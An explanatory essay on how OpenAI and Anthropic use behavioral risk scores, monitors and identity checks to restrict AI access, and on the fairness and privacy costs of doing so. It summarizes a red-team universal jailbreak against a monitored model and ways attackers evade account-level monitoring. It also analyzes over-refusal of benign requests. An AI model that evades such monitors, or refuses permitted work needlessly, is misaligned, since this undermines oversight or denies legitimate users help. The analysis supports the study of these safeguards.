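# Fairness and privacy costs of behavioral risk scoring to decide AI access

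## What a behavioral risk score is

A behavioral risk score is an estimate of how likely a user is to cause harm, based on the account's history and conduct. AI companies have begun to use these scores to decide which requests a model will answer for a particular person and, in serious cases, whether that person keeps the account. The practice is similar to how banks monitor for money laundering, and it raises similar concerns. A company may restrict people who have done nothing wrong, and it has to collect a lot of information about all its users to find the few who are likely to cause harm.

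Suppose two people each find a suspicious script on an office computer, paste it into ChatGPT, and ask in the same words what it does and which servers it contacts. This is ordinary defensive work, because cleaning up after malware requires knowing what it did. One person has used the same account for three years and has never been flagged. A monitoring system flags a request or account when a detector's output passes a threshold. The other person opened an account last week and has been asking about software flaws since then, perhaps because a new job requires it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, rates the newer account as higher risk, so ChatGPT refuses the newcomer's request but gives the long-standing customer a full analysis.

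The people are hypothetical, but OpenAI says it does treat users unequally in this way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a model it released in September 2026, describes a refusal boundary that OpenAI can tighten. The tighter setting rules out most of the dual-use cybersecurity help that the standard policy allows. Dual-use work, such as vulnerability research, can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI applies a stricter boundary of this kind to accounts it assesses as higher risk. It describes the evidence behind the assessment only as "a variety of signals", so an outsider cannot tell how much a short history counts against a user.

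### From signals to consequences

A scoring system collects signals, uses them to make an estimate, compares the estimate with a threshold and acts on the result. OpenAI has disclosed more about these steps for its system that estimates age than for the one that estimates danger. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals that include how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, usage patterns over time and the owner's stated age. A model uses these signals to estimate whether the owner is likely to be under 18. If it estimates that they are, ChatGPT may move the account to a version for teenagers and prompt the owner to verify their age, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Adults who verify their age get the ordinary version back.

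Scoring for misuse works the same way. The main signals come from detectors that scan prompts and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes how the company tracked each account's risk over time for a coding model, using "strikes" and escalation to expert reviewers. The word "score" here covers any such estimate, whether it is a probability, a tally or a label such as "higher risk". Crossing a threshold can lead to closer monitoring, stricter blocking, an invitation to apply for trusted access (a program that gives vetted users capabilities that others do not get), suspension or a ban. Account-level enforcement refers to restrictions that a company imposes on an account because of risk accumulated over time.

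The estimate, the threshold and the consequence can each go wrong separately, so it helps to distinguish them. The accuracy of the estimate is a statistical question, while choosing the threshold and the consequence requires deciding how much weight to give different people's losses. A small chance that a user is dangerous might justify a second look by an automated reviewer but not a ban. The consequence can also affect later estimates. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gives its monitors more context on high-risk users. That makes sense if the first estimate was right, but if it was wrong, the monitors now have more material for flagging the user again than they have for an unflagged user who behaves the same way.

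### Neighboring controls

A request-level filter checks one prompt or answer without regard to who sent it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a writer who asked Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, "What is protein?" in June 2026 and was switched to a weaker model. The filter misjudged only the question, and the error implied nothing about the writer. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* makes the same distinction between responses and accounts. The company can steer or stop a single response, and it separately investigates patterns of violations and acts on the account. In practice the two are connected, because much of a behavioral risk score consists of the output of request-level filters.

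An identity check establishes who someone is or what credentials they hold, regardless of what they have typed before. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a system that would put a question about viral surface proteins in a high-risk category and answer it only for a user with a biosafety certificate. The user's history would not affect the decision. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still classed such authorization schemes as hypothetical. OpenAI launched one in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and when it later set out the access levels for its model GPT-5.5, it listed malware analysis among the tasks for verified defenders. The newcomer with the suspicious script might therefore have a better chance of getting help by proving their identity than by waiting for a longer record. Step-up verification combines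 scores with identity checks, as a company demands proof of identity only after a flag or a request for a sensitive capability.

A regional or national block restricts access based on location or citizenship. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two new models offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The directive applied to foreign nationals regardless of their conduct.

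A credit limit looks more like a behavioral risk score, since lenders also base it on a customer's history. But a credit limit caps an amount to protect the lender's own money, and the lender eventually learns whether the borrower paid. An AI company has far less to check its estimates against, because it often never learns what a user did with an answer, let alone what a refused user would have done.

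### Why companies look at the user

The safety case for scoring starts from the fact that a filter can't always tell from a request's text whether the sender means harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex card calls cybersecurity capabilities "inherently dual-use" and names malware analysis and penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weak points) as defensive work that relies on the same techniques as crime. A hospital's security team and an extortion gang can send identical requests, and a filter that reads only the request must treat them alike. Biology has the same difficulty. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, notes that training data on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing all such data would severely degrade the model for legitimate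 science.

Users can explain why they want an answer, but they may be lying. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* points to jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, that succeed by posing as legitimate requests. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* argues that safety systems lack trustworthy information about who is asking and why. A record of a user's past conduct supplies some of this information. It is weaker evidence than a verified credential but harder to fake than a statement of good intentions.

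The other reason is that serious misuse tends to take many steps. OpenAI concluded from its threat modeling for GPT-5.3-Codex that frontier cyber risk is best assessed by operation or campaign rather than by single action. A user can combine individually permissible steps, across sessions and accounts, into a harmful workflow. For biological weapons, OpenAI similarly expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about one answer that gets past one safeguard than about persistent probing.

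Repeated attempts can also defeat filters. The UK government's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours on GPT-5.3-Codex with its conversation monitor switched on and produced a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many prohibited requests. With up to 200 tries, the jailbreak reached a success rate of 77.8 percent on a set of prohibited cybersecurity requests. A company that tallies blocked attempts by account can treat a long run of them as a strong warning sign, which it would miss if it judged each try separately. This seems the best single argument for account-level enforcement, because the company does not have to infer a user's intent from one message.

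Scoring could spare ordinary users some refusals. A filter that ignores who sent a request has to apply the same threshold to everyone, and a cautious company will set that threshold to block some harmless requests too. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin". It includes some benign and some low-risk dual-use requests, and Anthropic made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. With information about users, a company could keep the wide margin for a few accounts and narrow it for the rest. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum listed systems that adjust their sensitivity based on a user's history as a promising line of research. The remaining refusals would be concentrated on users with worse scores.

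Account history can also miss attackers. Someone who spreads the work over several accounts leaves a short, unremarkable record on each, and someone who steals an account in good standing inherits its reputation. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised accounts among trusted users, and its list of remaining risks for GPT-5.3-Codex includes banned users who return under new identities. Returning offenders give a company reason to be wary of new accounts, but that wariness also affects honest new users.

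### The vocabulary of errors

A scoring system can flag a legitimate user, which is a false positive, or miss someone who is misusing the model, which is a false negative. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 users, 100 are misusing a model. This 10% rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of the real rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusing the model | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
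| Legitimate | 45 (false positives) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of accounts whose users are actually misusing them, here 100 of 1,000, or 10 percent. Recall is the share of those accounts that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate users' accounts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flagged accounts whose users are actually misusing them, here 80 of 125, or 64 percent.

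People often confuse the false positive rate with precision. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate users who get flagged, while precision is the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the detector. A false positive rate of 5 percent therefore doesn't mean that 95 percent of flags are right, and in this table 36 percent of them are wrong.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the company lowers it and now catches 95 of the 100 misusers, while the number of legitimate users flagged rises from 45 to 180. Recall rises to 95 percent, but precision drops to about 35 percent, since only 95 of the 275 flags are correct. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on what the 15 additional misusers would have done and how much a flag harms the 135 additional legitimate users.

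OpenAI has published recall and precision figures for the monitor that reviewed cybersecurity conversations with GPT-5.3-Codex. On users' prompts, the monitor had a recall of 77.8 percent and a precision of 37.1 percent. On the model's responses, it had a recall of 88.8 percent and a precision of 24.1 percent, which means that about three in four of the responses it flagged did not belong to the risky categories. OpenAI deliberately filled the test with hard cases, such as borderline requests and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, so the figures do not describe performance on ordinary traffic. OpenAI states that it optimized for high recall and accepted lower precision, and that its safeguards will sometimes block low-risk use as a result. It also lists limited precision among its remaining safety risks, because false alarms add to reviewers' backlog and can delay the discovery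 of a real attacker.

These percentages measure how well monitors classify text, whereas a risk score is a judgment about a person. Even if a monitor correctly classifies a conversation as exploit development, the company can still be wrong about the user, who may be a penetration tester under contract. Good results on content therefore do not show that a company judges accounts well. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "coarse tool" in a dual-use field and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

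### Three kinds of cost

Wrongful restriction is the most visible harm: a legitimate user loses an answer, a capability or an account. OpenAI warns that its extra checks can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Restrictions can also affect people other than the user who was flagged. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the rules for businesses that build on its models, an entire organization can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organization has not given each end user a separate identifier.

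The overall false positive rate doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. Suppose that 90 of the 900 legitimate users in the table are security professionals and that they account for 30 of the 45 false positives. Their false positive rate is then 33 percent, while everyone else's is just under 2 percent, so the overall rate of 5 percent is accurate but describes neither group. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule puts a heavier burden on one group without mentioning it. A risk score can do this through any signal that correlates with a job, a country or a way of working.

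Unlike the other two harms, loss of privacy does not require an error. A company can score conduct over time only if it examines that conduct and keeps some record of it. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members run such systems, acknowledges that comprehensive logging raises significant privacy concerns and that human review can expose sensitive material to the reviewers. Attempts to reduce the other harms can also make this one worse. More data may make the estimate more accurate, and a passport scan may clear a wrongly flagged user, but both require the user to give up more information. Users with good scores lose privacy too. The long-standing customer with the suspicious script benefits from three clean years only because software checked three years of use and stored the result.

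## How AI companies score accounts and restrict them

OpenAI has described in some detail, across several system cards, how it turns single messages into a judgment about an account. The February 2026 card for GPT-5.3-Codex covers the parts of the system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, lists the consequences, and the September card for GPT-6 Astra adds a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers risky. The newcomer with the suspicious script, whose account is a week old, can show how these parts work together.

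### From a message to a mark on the account

The newcomer's messages and the model's replies first pass through a topical classifier, a fast model that decides only whether the text concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI set it to catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content. A hit is very weak evidence of misuse, since a student revising for a network security exam should also trigger it.

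Text that sets it off goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The reasoner decides where the content belongs in a taxonomy of threats. In February the main cybersecurity categories were:

- low-risk dual-use: legitimate or educational security work that could still help an attacker
- high-risk dual-use: complex exploitation techniques, large-scale scanning or vulnerability research by an AI agent, so long as nothing destructive happens
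- harmful actions: working malware, theft of passwords or data, and other damage to someone else's systems

The newcomer's question is hard to classify. Explaining what a script does sounds educational, but OpenAI listed malware reverse engineering among the uses its trusted access program supports, which suggests a thorough analysis could count as high-risk.

With GPT-5.6, the reasoner blocks responses it classifies as high-risk, though vetted users get a more permissive setting. For Sol and Terra, the two larger models in that family, OpenAI added detectors that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. When the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the response pauses while a separate check determines whether to stop it, so a new user may see a reply pause and then continue.

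OpenAI also uses the monitor's output to track signals about each account, to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, and to find advanced attackers worth investigating. Strikes are part of this tracking. A wrong verdict on one message can therefore both block a harmless answer and add to the evidence against the account. The enforcement passages in the February and July cards do not state how many strikes lead to a review, whether a borderline request counts as much as an attempt to steal passwords, or whether old strikes expire.

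An account that reaches a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. In February, OpenAI said this process weighs the potential for real-world harm and the user's apparent intent. Its policies prohibit malicious activity, and OpenAI may also act against dual-use activity if it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". The examples in the July card are repeated attempts to chain exploits together, to do vulnerability research on a large scale, or to get usable biological or chemical help that the policy prohibits.

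OpenAI estimates that a model meaningfully helps an attacker in a cyber operation only over dozens to hundreds of turns, so anyone attempting one will probably leave a long record. Penetration testers also leave long records, because their job involves chaining exploits. Repeated activity therefore helps a company tell serious users from casual ones more than it helps tell attackers from defenders.

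Heavy use could trigger step-up verification even without signs of bad intent. Under the February rules, anyone who logged in could use GPT-5.3-Codex's advanced cybersecurity capabilities by default, but users who frequently used the high-risk dual-use ones had to verify their identity to keep access to them. If the newcomer's new job is in security, routine daily work could be enough to trigger this requirement.

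### What can happen to the account

If a review goes against a new user, OpenAI can monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, prompt the user to apply for trusted access, or cut off access to frontier biology or cybersecurity capabilities. In cases of higher concern, it can suspend or ban the account.

These options range from mild to severe, but OpenAI does not promise to try the milder ones first. Its choice depends on the product and the circumstances, and it reserves the right to change its thresholds and practices. Two people with similar histories could be treated differently because one used ChatGPT and the other used the API, which lets programmers connect their own software to a model.

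The equivalent list in February included only a warning, restricted access to frontier cybersecurity capabilities, and suspension or a ban. OpenAI still issues warnings, and its help page about them lists attempts to get around its safety filters as a common reason, along with prompts or outputs that break its content rules. Most of the measures new to the July list are mild, and they let reviewers act on an ambiguous account without taking capabilities away. Each mistake therefore does less harm, but mistakes may also become more frequent, since a company that can just tighten a filter has less reason to wait for strong evidence.

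The filters have become stricter for everyone. OpenAI reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that this hinders benign users, and it lets people in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. Retrying helps with the immediate task, but it is less clear how the block affects the account's record. If every block counted as a strike, stricter filters would push more accounts toward review even if nobody's conduct had changed, unless OpenAI raised the thresholds.

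### The higher-risk setting in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI trained Astra itself to apply a stricter boundary to higher-risk accounts, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Unlike stricter filtering, this lets the model decline a question from such an account even when no outside detector has flagged it.

These accounts mostly lose help with dual-use work. OpenAI's standard policy for GPT-5.6, since updated for Astra, gives an idea of what that work includes. It permitted security education, debugging, automating a company's security operations and person-led searches for vulnerabilities in code, all of which a junior analyst might do in a week.

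The published numbers give little indication of how many more refusals a higher-risk user gets. For biology, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 0.977 on safe completion at the stricter boundary. That score measures how reliably the model avoids giving disallowed help, not how many legitimate requests it refuses. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as a comparison between two models, not two kinds of account, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the stricter boundary.

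The evidence is clearer on what happens when OpenAI loosens the rules for a user. OpenAI tested Astra with and without Daybreak Blue, a setting for vetted defenders. When asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completed 92 percent of the tasks with the setting and 2.4 percent without it. On tasks that simulate an attack with the target's permission, it completed 76.9 percent with the setting and 7.4 percent without it. For this kind of work, whether the model helps depends largely on the user's status.

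These results also suggest that the higher-risk setting harms honest users mostly by restricting the milder work that ordinary accounts can still do, such as reviewing code or learning how an attack works. Ordinary accounts already get very little help with exploits, so the setting can't reduce that help much further.

A better test would measure both how often the model refuses harmful requests and how often it allows benign ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, did this for Astra's biological safeguards as a whole. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it allowed 95.3 percent of benign requests, compared with 99 percent for Sol. Running the same test on Astra at both the standard and stricter boundaries would give a fair idea of how much more often it would refuse a legitimate biologist's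 requests after a higher-risk rating.

The extra context on higher-risk accounts should help monitors catch attacks that a user spreads over several sessions. The card does not specify how many earlier conversations the monitors can use or how long an account stays in the higher-risk group. OpenAI also combines signals across conversations in a separate safeguard called safety context, which it has tested on conversations about self-harm and violence.

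On September 22, OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the safeguards described for their GPT-5.6 counterparts rather than Astra's. The July list of consequences therefore still applies to people who use those models.

### When one account serves thousands of people

Scoring by account works badly when the account belongs to a business. Suppose a company builds a tutoring app on OpenAI's models and serves 20,000 students through one API account. One student keeps asking how to make a toxin. All the students' requests reach OpenAI under the company's name, so without further information OpenAI can only hold the company responsible.

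According to OpenAI's developer documentation, if an organization repeatedly reaches a high risk threshold, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organization's access to the model. In the example, 19,999 students would lose their tutor because of something another student typed.

Safety identifiers exist to prevent this. A safety identifier is a stable code that the business attaches to each request to show which of its users sent it. OpenAI advises businesses to create the code by hashing an email address or internal user number, scrambling it so that OpenAI doesn't receive the original. OpenAI can then act against the one student. As a mild first step, it may delay the student's answers while it runs extra checks. If a check fails, the request stops before any text appears. When OpenAI is highly confident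 that the student has violated its policies, it blocks the identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one.

The arrangement protects the other students, but it depends on the business. OpenAI recommends identifiers but does not require them. A business that uses several of OpenAI's interfaces has to send the same identifier through each one, because identifiers do not carry over between them. The business also has to stop blocked users from signing up again, and it can still lose its own access if violations continue. The documentation currently ties restrictions on identifiers to suspicious biological or chemical activity, while the system cards also describe identifiers as part of cybersecurity enforcement.

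The change can hurt a student whom OpenAI flags by mistake. Without identifiers, OpenAI warns the tutoring company, which has several days to investigate and reason to take the warning seriously because its own access is at risk. If identifiers are included, the student could lose access while the company keeps its own. The student has no account with OpenAI and may not know whose models the app uses.

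### Age prediction in ChatGPT

The clearest documented use of account age and time of day is OpenAI's age prediction system, which is unrelated to weapons or hacking. OpenAI began rolling it out on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. According to OpenAI's current help page, the system may consider account age, the hours when a user is active, and the general topics the user talks about. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user gave at sign-up.

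When OpenAI lacks confidence about a user's age or has incomplete information, it defaults "to a safer experience" and treats the user as a minor. The teenage version limits graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, depictions of self-harm and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. These limits may be a real nuisance for an adult who writes crime fiction, but they are much milder than a ban because the account stays open and remains useful for most purposes.

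The default shifts errors onto adults, and probably onto some adults more than others. A new account gives the system little data, so an adult who has just joined seems more likely to fall in the uncertain group than one with years of ordinary use. But the system can still update its prediction and move someone with a long history from the adult version to the teenage one.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were tagged as teenagers and disliked having to give up personal information to correct the mistake. These complaints show that errors happen but not how common they are, because adults who were classified correctly had nothing to complain about. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no accuracy figure, and the help page says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

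An adult wrongly labeled a minor can correct the error by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account. Through verification, OpenAI also learns whether its predictions were right in at least some cases, which it mostly can't do when it scores accounts for misuse. If many people it labels as minors turn out to be adults, it can adjust the model. The sample is skewed, since adults who don't mind the restrictions may never verify, but it is still much more useful than having no data.

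OpenAI's age system shows that the company can compute account age and the times of day a user is active, but OpenAI does not say whether its misuse scoring uses either signal. Account age would be an obvious candidate because some banned users return with new accounts. Times of activity would be harder to justify, since they might reveal little more than a user's time zone or work shift.

### How Anthropic treats repeat violations and age

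Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make the company's detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may apply them temporarily to users who repeatedly violate its policies, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations. As with OpenAI's higher-risk setting, the same request can get a different response depending on who sends it. Anthropic explains what triggers the restriction and that it can end more plainly than OpenAI does in its enforcement passages. However, it does not give the number of violations or the length of the period. It also acknowledges that its detectors will produce false positives and false negatives, so a user wrongly flagged several times could count as a repeat violator.

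In cybersecurity, Anthropic relies more on default blocks. As of July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked requests into two groups. The first was prohibited work, such as writing ransomware, which has little or no defensive use. The second was high-risk dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, which Anthropic would unblock for professionals who applied to its verification program and were approved. In an October description of that program, Anthropic warned that its classifiers might also interrupt malware analysis.

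Under these rules, the two people with the suspicious script would probably fare alike. The classifier might interrupt either of them, and three years of good behavior would not exempt the long-standing customer. Both would have to apply for the tier of access that covers malware analysis, which is open to individuals on paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic's approach doesn't penalize the newcomer for being new, but it interrupts a long-standing customer whom OpenAI might have trusted. After approval, the program by default requires human review of automated safety flags, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

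Approval covers an organization, unless someone applies as an individual. On Anthropic's Team plan, it covers every user. An employee who switches to a personal account is no longer covered, because Anthropic treats that account as a separate organization. By contrast, a safety identifier makes it possible to block one person within a business.

The companies differ most on age. Claude is for adults only, so a user whom Anthropic takes for a minor can't be moved to a version for teenagers. In December 2025 the company announced that it would flag users it suspects are under 18 and automatically deactivate their accounts, Gizmodo reported. Its privacy policy, revised in June 2026, allows it to ask existing users to verify their age if there are signs that they are minors. SQ Magazine reported that the options include a selfie from which Yoti, an age-verification company, estimates the user's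 age.

Some of the information comes from app stores, which new laws in certain US states require to verify users' ages and pass the result to app developers. According to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*, a person the store identifies as under 18 may be unable to open a Claude account or sign in to an existing one on a phone. An adult whose app store profile has the wrong birth date could also lose access, even though Anthropic made no behavioral estimate.

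An adult mistaken for a minor therefore loses access to some content on ChatGPT and may lose the whole account on Claude. This gives Anthropic a reason to require stronger evidence before it acts, but it also faces pressure to act more readily. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews technology for families, concluded in a risk assessment that Claude's age checks "aren't reliable or sufficient". A company that responds to such criticism by flagging more suspected minors will usually flag more adults too.

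Anthropic's grounds for banning a Claude account include age, repeated violations, breaches of its terms of service, and creating the account from an unsupported location. A ban for signing up from an unsupported location is not evidence that the person meant any harm.

| Signal | Purpose | Possible consequence | Not stated in the company's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: monitor verdicts and repeated attempts, tracked by account | Find cyber, biological and chemical misuse | More monitoring, stricter blocking, a prompt to seek trusted access, lost capabilities, suspension or a ban | The full list of signals, the thresholds, and the weight and lifetime of a strike |
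| OpenAI: frequent high-risk dual-use work (GPT-5.3-Codex) | Establish who the heavy users are | An identity check to keep advanced capabilities | How much use counts as frequent |
| OpenAI: a higher-risk rating (GPT-6 Astra) | Limit dual-use help and catch attacks split across sessions | More refusals, and monitors that read more context | What leads to the rating, how long it lasts and how far back the monitors read |
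| OpenAI: activity under a safety identifier | Find the responsible person within a business | Delayed answers or a block on that person | How much evidence makes a violation "high confidence" |
| OpenAI: account age, hours of activity, usage patterns, topics and stated age | Estimate whether a user is under 18 | The teenage version of ChatGPT | The weight of each signal, the error rate, and whether misuse scoring uses the same signals |
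| Anthropic: repeated policy violations | Restrain repeat violators | Temporarily more sensitive filters, or a ban | How many violations it takes and how long the filters last |

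## How much a flag says about a user's intent

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat a run of flags as evidence about the person behind an account. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The same request can be harmless or harmful, depending on who sends it.
2. Past conduct helps separate harmful users from harmless ones.
3. Restricting some accounts by degrees burdens legitimate users less than refusing everyone.
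4. A good score is costly for an attacker to obtain.

Each premise is partly true. The one about past conduct is the hardest to support, because misuse is probably rare and even a good detector's flags for rare behavior are often wrong.

### The same words from different people

When OpenAI opened its trusted access program for cybersecurity in February 2026, it gave "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of an ambiguous request. The request could come from a developer who plans to fix the flaws or from a thief who stole the code. OpenAI acknowledged that, because of this ambiguity, restrictions meant to prevent harm had "created friction for good-faith work."

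The premise applies only to a middle range of requests, though. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask for help stealing passwords, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse that request whoever makes it. At the other extreme, users should be able to ask what a protein is whatever their record. Knowing the user helps with requests between these extremes, and a restriction that extends beyond them needs some other justification.

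According to its help page on additional safety checks, OpenAI may temporarily check every request an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject, if the account has recently made many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's systems consider risky. The checks can apply across ChatGPT and Codex, so a security analyst who spent the morning on exploits in Codex might wait longer for ChatGPT to translate a letter in the afternoon. OpenAI has a reason to check this widely, since its GPT-5.3-Codex card lists attacks split into harmless-looking steps as an under-studied risk.

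A person's purpose can also change while the account stays the same. A penetration tester may have permission to attack one client's network but not another organization's. OpenAI prohibits dual-use work that exceeds the user's authorization, but three years of authorized tests are weak evidence that the current target has agreed.

### What a flag does to the odds

In a hypothetical example, an AI company has 10 million accounts, and people are misusing 1 in 10,000 of them, or 1,000 accounts. The company's detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, so it flags 900 misused accounts and about 99,990 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are misused, is therefore about 0.9 percent.

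Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows where this result comes from. It is simplest with odds. Before any flag, the odds that a given account is misused are 1 to 9,999. The detector flags 90 percent of misused accounts and 1 percent of legitimate ones, so a flag is 90 times as likely on a misused account. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and the rule is a multiplication:

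odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

Multiplying 1 to 9,999 by 90 gives odds of about 1 to 111. The flag is strong evidence, but it starts from such a low base rate that the account is still almost certainly legitimate. The same detector would look excellent in a population where misuse was common:

| Share of accounts misused | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision |
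|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 1 to 1.1 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 9,999 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |

To make half its flags correct at the lowest base rate, the company would have to cut the false positive rate from 1 percent to about 0.009 percent, or one legitimate account in 11,000, without losing any recall.

The flag is still useful to an investigator. A flagged account is about 89 times as likely to be misused as one picked at random, and an investigator who examined only the flagged 1 percent of accounts would find 90 percent of the misuse. Problems arise when a company treats the flag as a conclusion about the person.

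The real base rate is unknown, and it depends on what counts as misuse. OpenAI's threat model separates conventional abuse, such as phishing and basic malware, from sustained campaigns that could cause severe harm. If both count, the base rate is higher and more flags are correct, but many of those flags will concern fairly minor offenses. If only severe campaigns count, each correct flag is more valuable, but correct flags are much rarer.

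OpenAI faced a similar problem when forecasting how often its models break content rules. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy, but warned that the automatic labels behind such estimates may have limited precision, especially for rare behavior. Although the estimate measures violations in the model's answers rather than misused accounts, it shows that a rate near 1 in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of violation.

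### OpenAI's published error figures

The GPT-5.3-Codex monitor had 77.8 percent recall and 37.1 percent precision on prompts, and 88.8 percent recall and 24.1 percent precision on responses. These figures come from a test of deliberately hard cases and are not production rates. The jailbreaks in the test should lower the measured recall, and the borderline cases should lower the measured precision. Cybersecurity experts labeled each example by hand and compared their judgments, but OpenAI acknowledges that experts may still disagree about edge cases.

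Most conversations in ordinary traffic are easy to classify, which should raise the monitor's precision, but violations are also much rarer there, which lowers it. Suppose one in five of the test prompts was a violation (OpenAI does not give the actual share). The monitor would then have flagged about a third of the acceptable prompts, and its likelihood ratio would have been only 2.4. The ratio must be far higher on ordinary traffic, but without knowing how much higher, an outsider can't tell whether 37.1 percent understates or overstates the monitor's precision there.

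OpenAI's table of results for the GPT-5.6 monitors gives recall but not precision, the share of flags that are correct. The whole monitoring system caught 94.8 percent of the biology cases and 80.6 percent of the cybersecurity cases in a new, deliberately difficult test. But a monitor that flagged every conversation would have 100 percent recall. A precision figure would help show how much of the tenfold increase in cybersecurity activity blocked on Sol is legitimate work.

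OpenAI reports that Sol itself did not refuse harmless biology questions 98.9 percent of the time, up from 91.7 percent for GPT-5.5. This is an improvement, but the monitor can still block an answer that the model would have given.

### Adding a second signal

A company can raise precision by combining detectors. Suppose it adds a second detector that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently, so that a legitimate user flagged by the first is no more likely than other legitimate users to be flagged by the second. If the company acts only on accounts that both detectors flag, it acts on 810 of the 1,000 misused accounts and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Precision rises from 0.9 percent to about 45 percent, while recall falls to 81 percent. Also requiring a flag from a third such detector would raise precision to nearly 99 percent and lower recall to 73 percent.

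The best statistical argument for scoring an account over time is that several pieces of evidence, none convincing alone, can together identify a rare attacker quite reliably.

The result depends heavily on the two detectors being independent. Suppose both react to the vocabulary of security work, so that 30 percent of the legitimate users flagged by the first are also flagged by the second. Both then flag about 30,000 legitimate accounts, and precision is 2.6 percent instead of 45 percent, even though each detector still has a false positive rate of 1 percent when tested on a similar population.

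OpenAI's recall figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that its own checks overlap in a similar way. On cybersecurity, the prompt check caught 74.9 percent of cases and the response check caught 79.8 percent. If both checks covered the same cases and missed them independently, only about 5 percent would have escaped both, but the system as a whole missed 19.4 percent. The card does not explain exactly how the overall figure combines the other two, but on the natural reading, the two checks together caught little more than the response check alone. These figures measure missed cases, not false alarms, though two checks that miss the same attacks could easily misjudge the same honest users.

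OpenAI tries to avoid this in biology by training the model's refusals separately from its classifiers, to "decorrelate" the safeguards. Separate training helps when errors come from quirks of a particular classifier, but it helps less when legitimate and harmful requests look alike, because any system has to judge the same ambiguous text.

### Account age and hours of use

Account age does not depend on the text, but it is still weak evidence of misuse because so many honest people have new accounts. Suppose 30 percent of misused accounts are less than a month old, compared with 10 percent of legitimate ones. The company would then have 300 new accounts that are misused and almost a million that are legitimate. Knowing only that an account is new would raise the probability of misuse from 0.01 percent to 0.03 percent.

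In this invented population, if the detector flagged both users, the newcomer with the suspicious script would have a 2.6 percent chance of being a misuser and the long-standing customer a 0.7 percent chance. The company has some reason to look at the newcomer first, but little reason to conclude that the newcomer is dangerous and the customer safe, since both are very probably honest.

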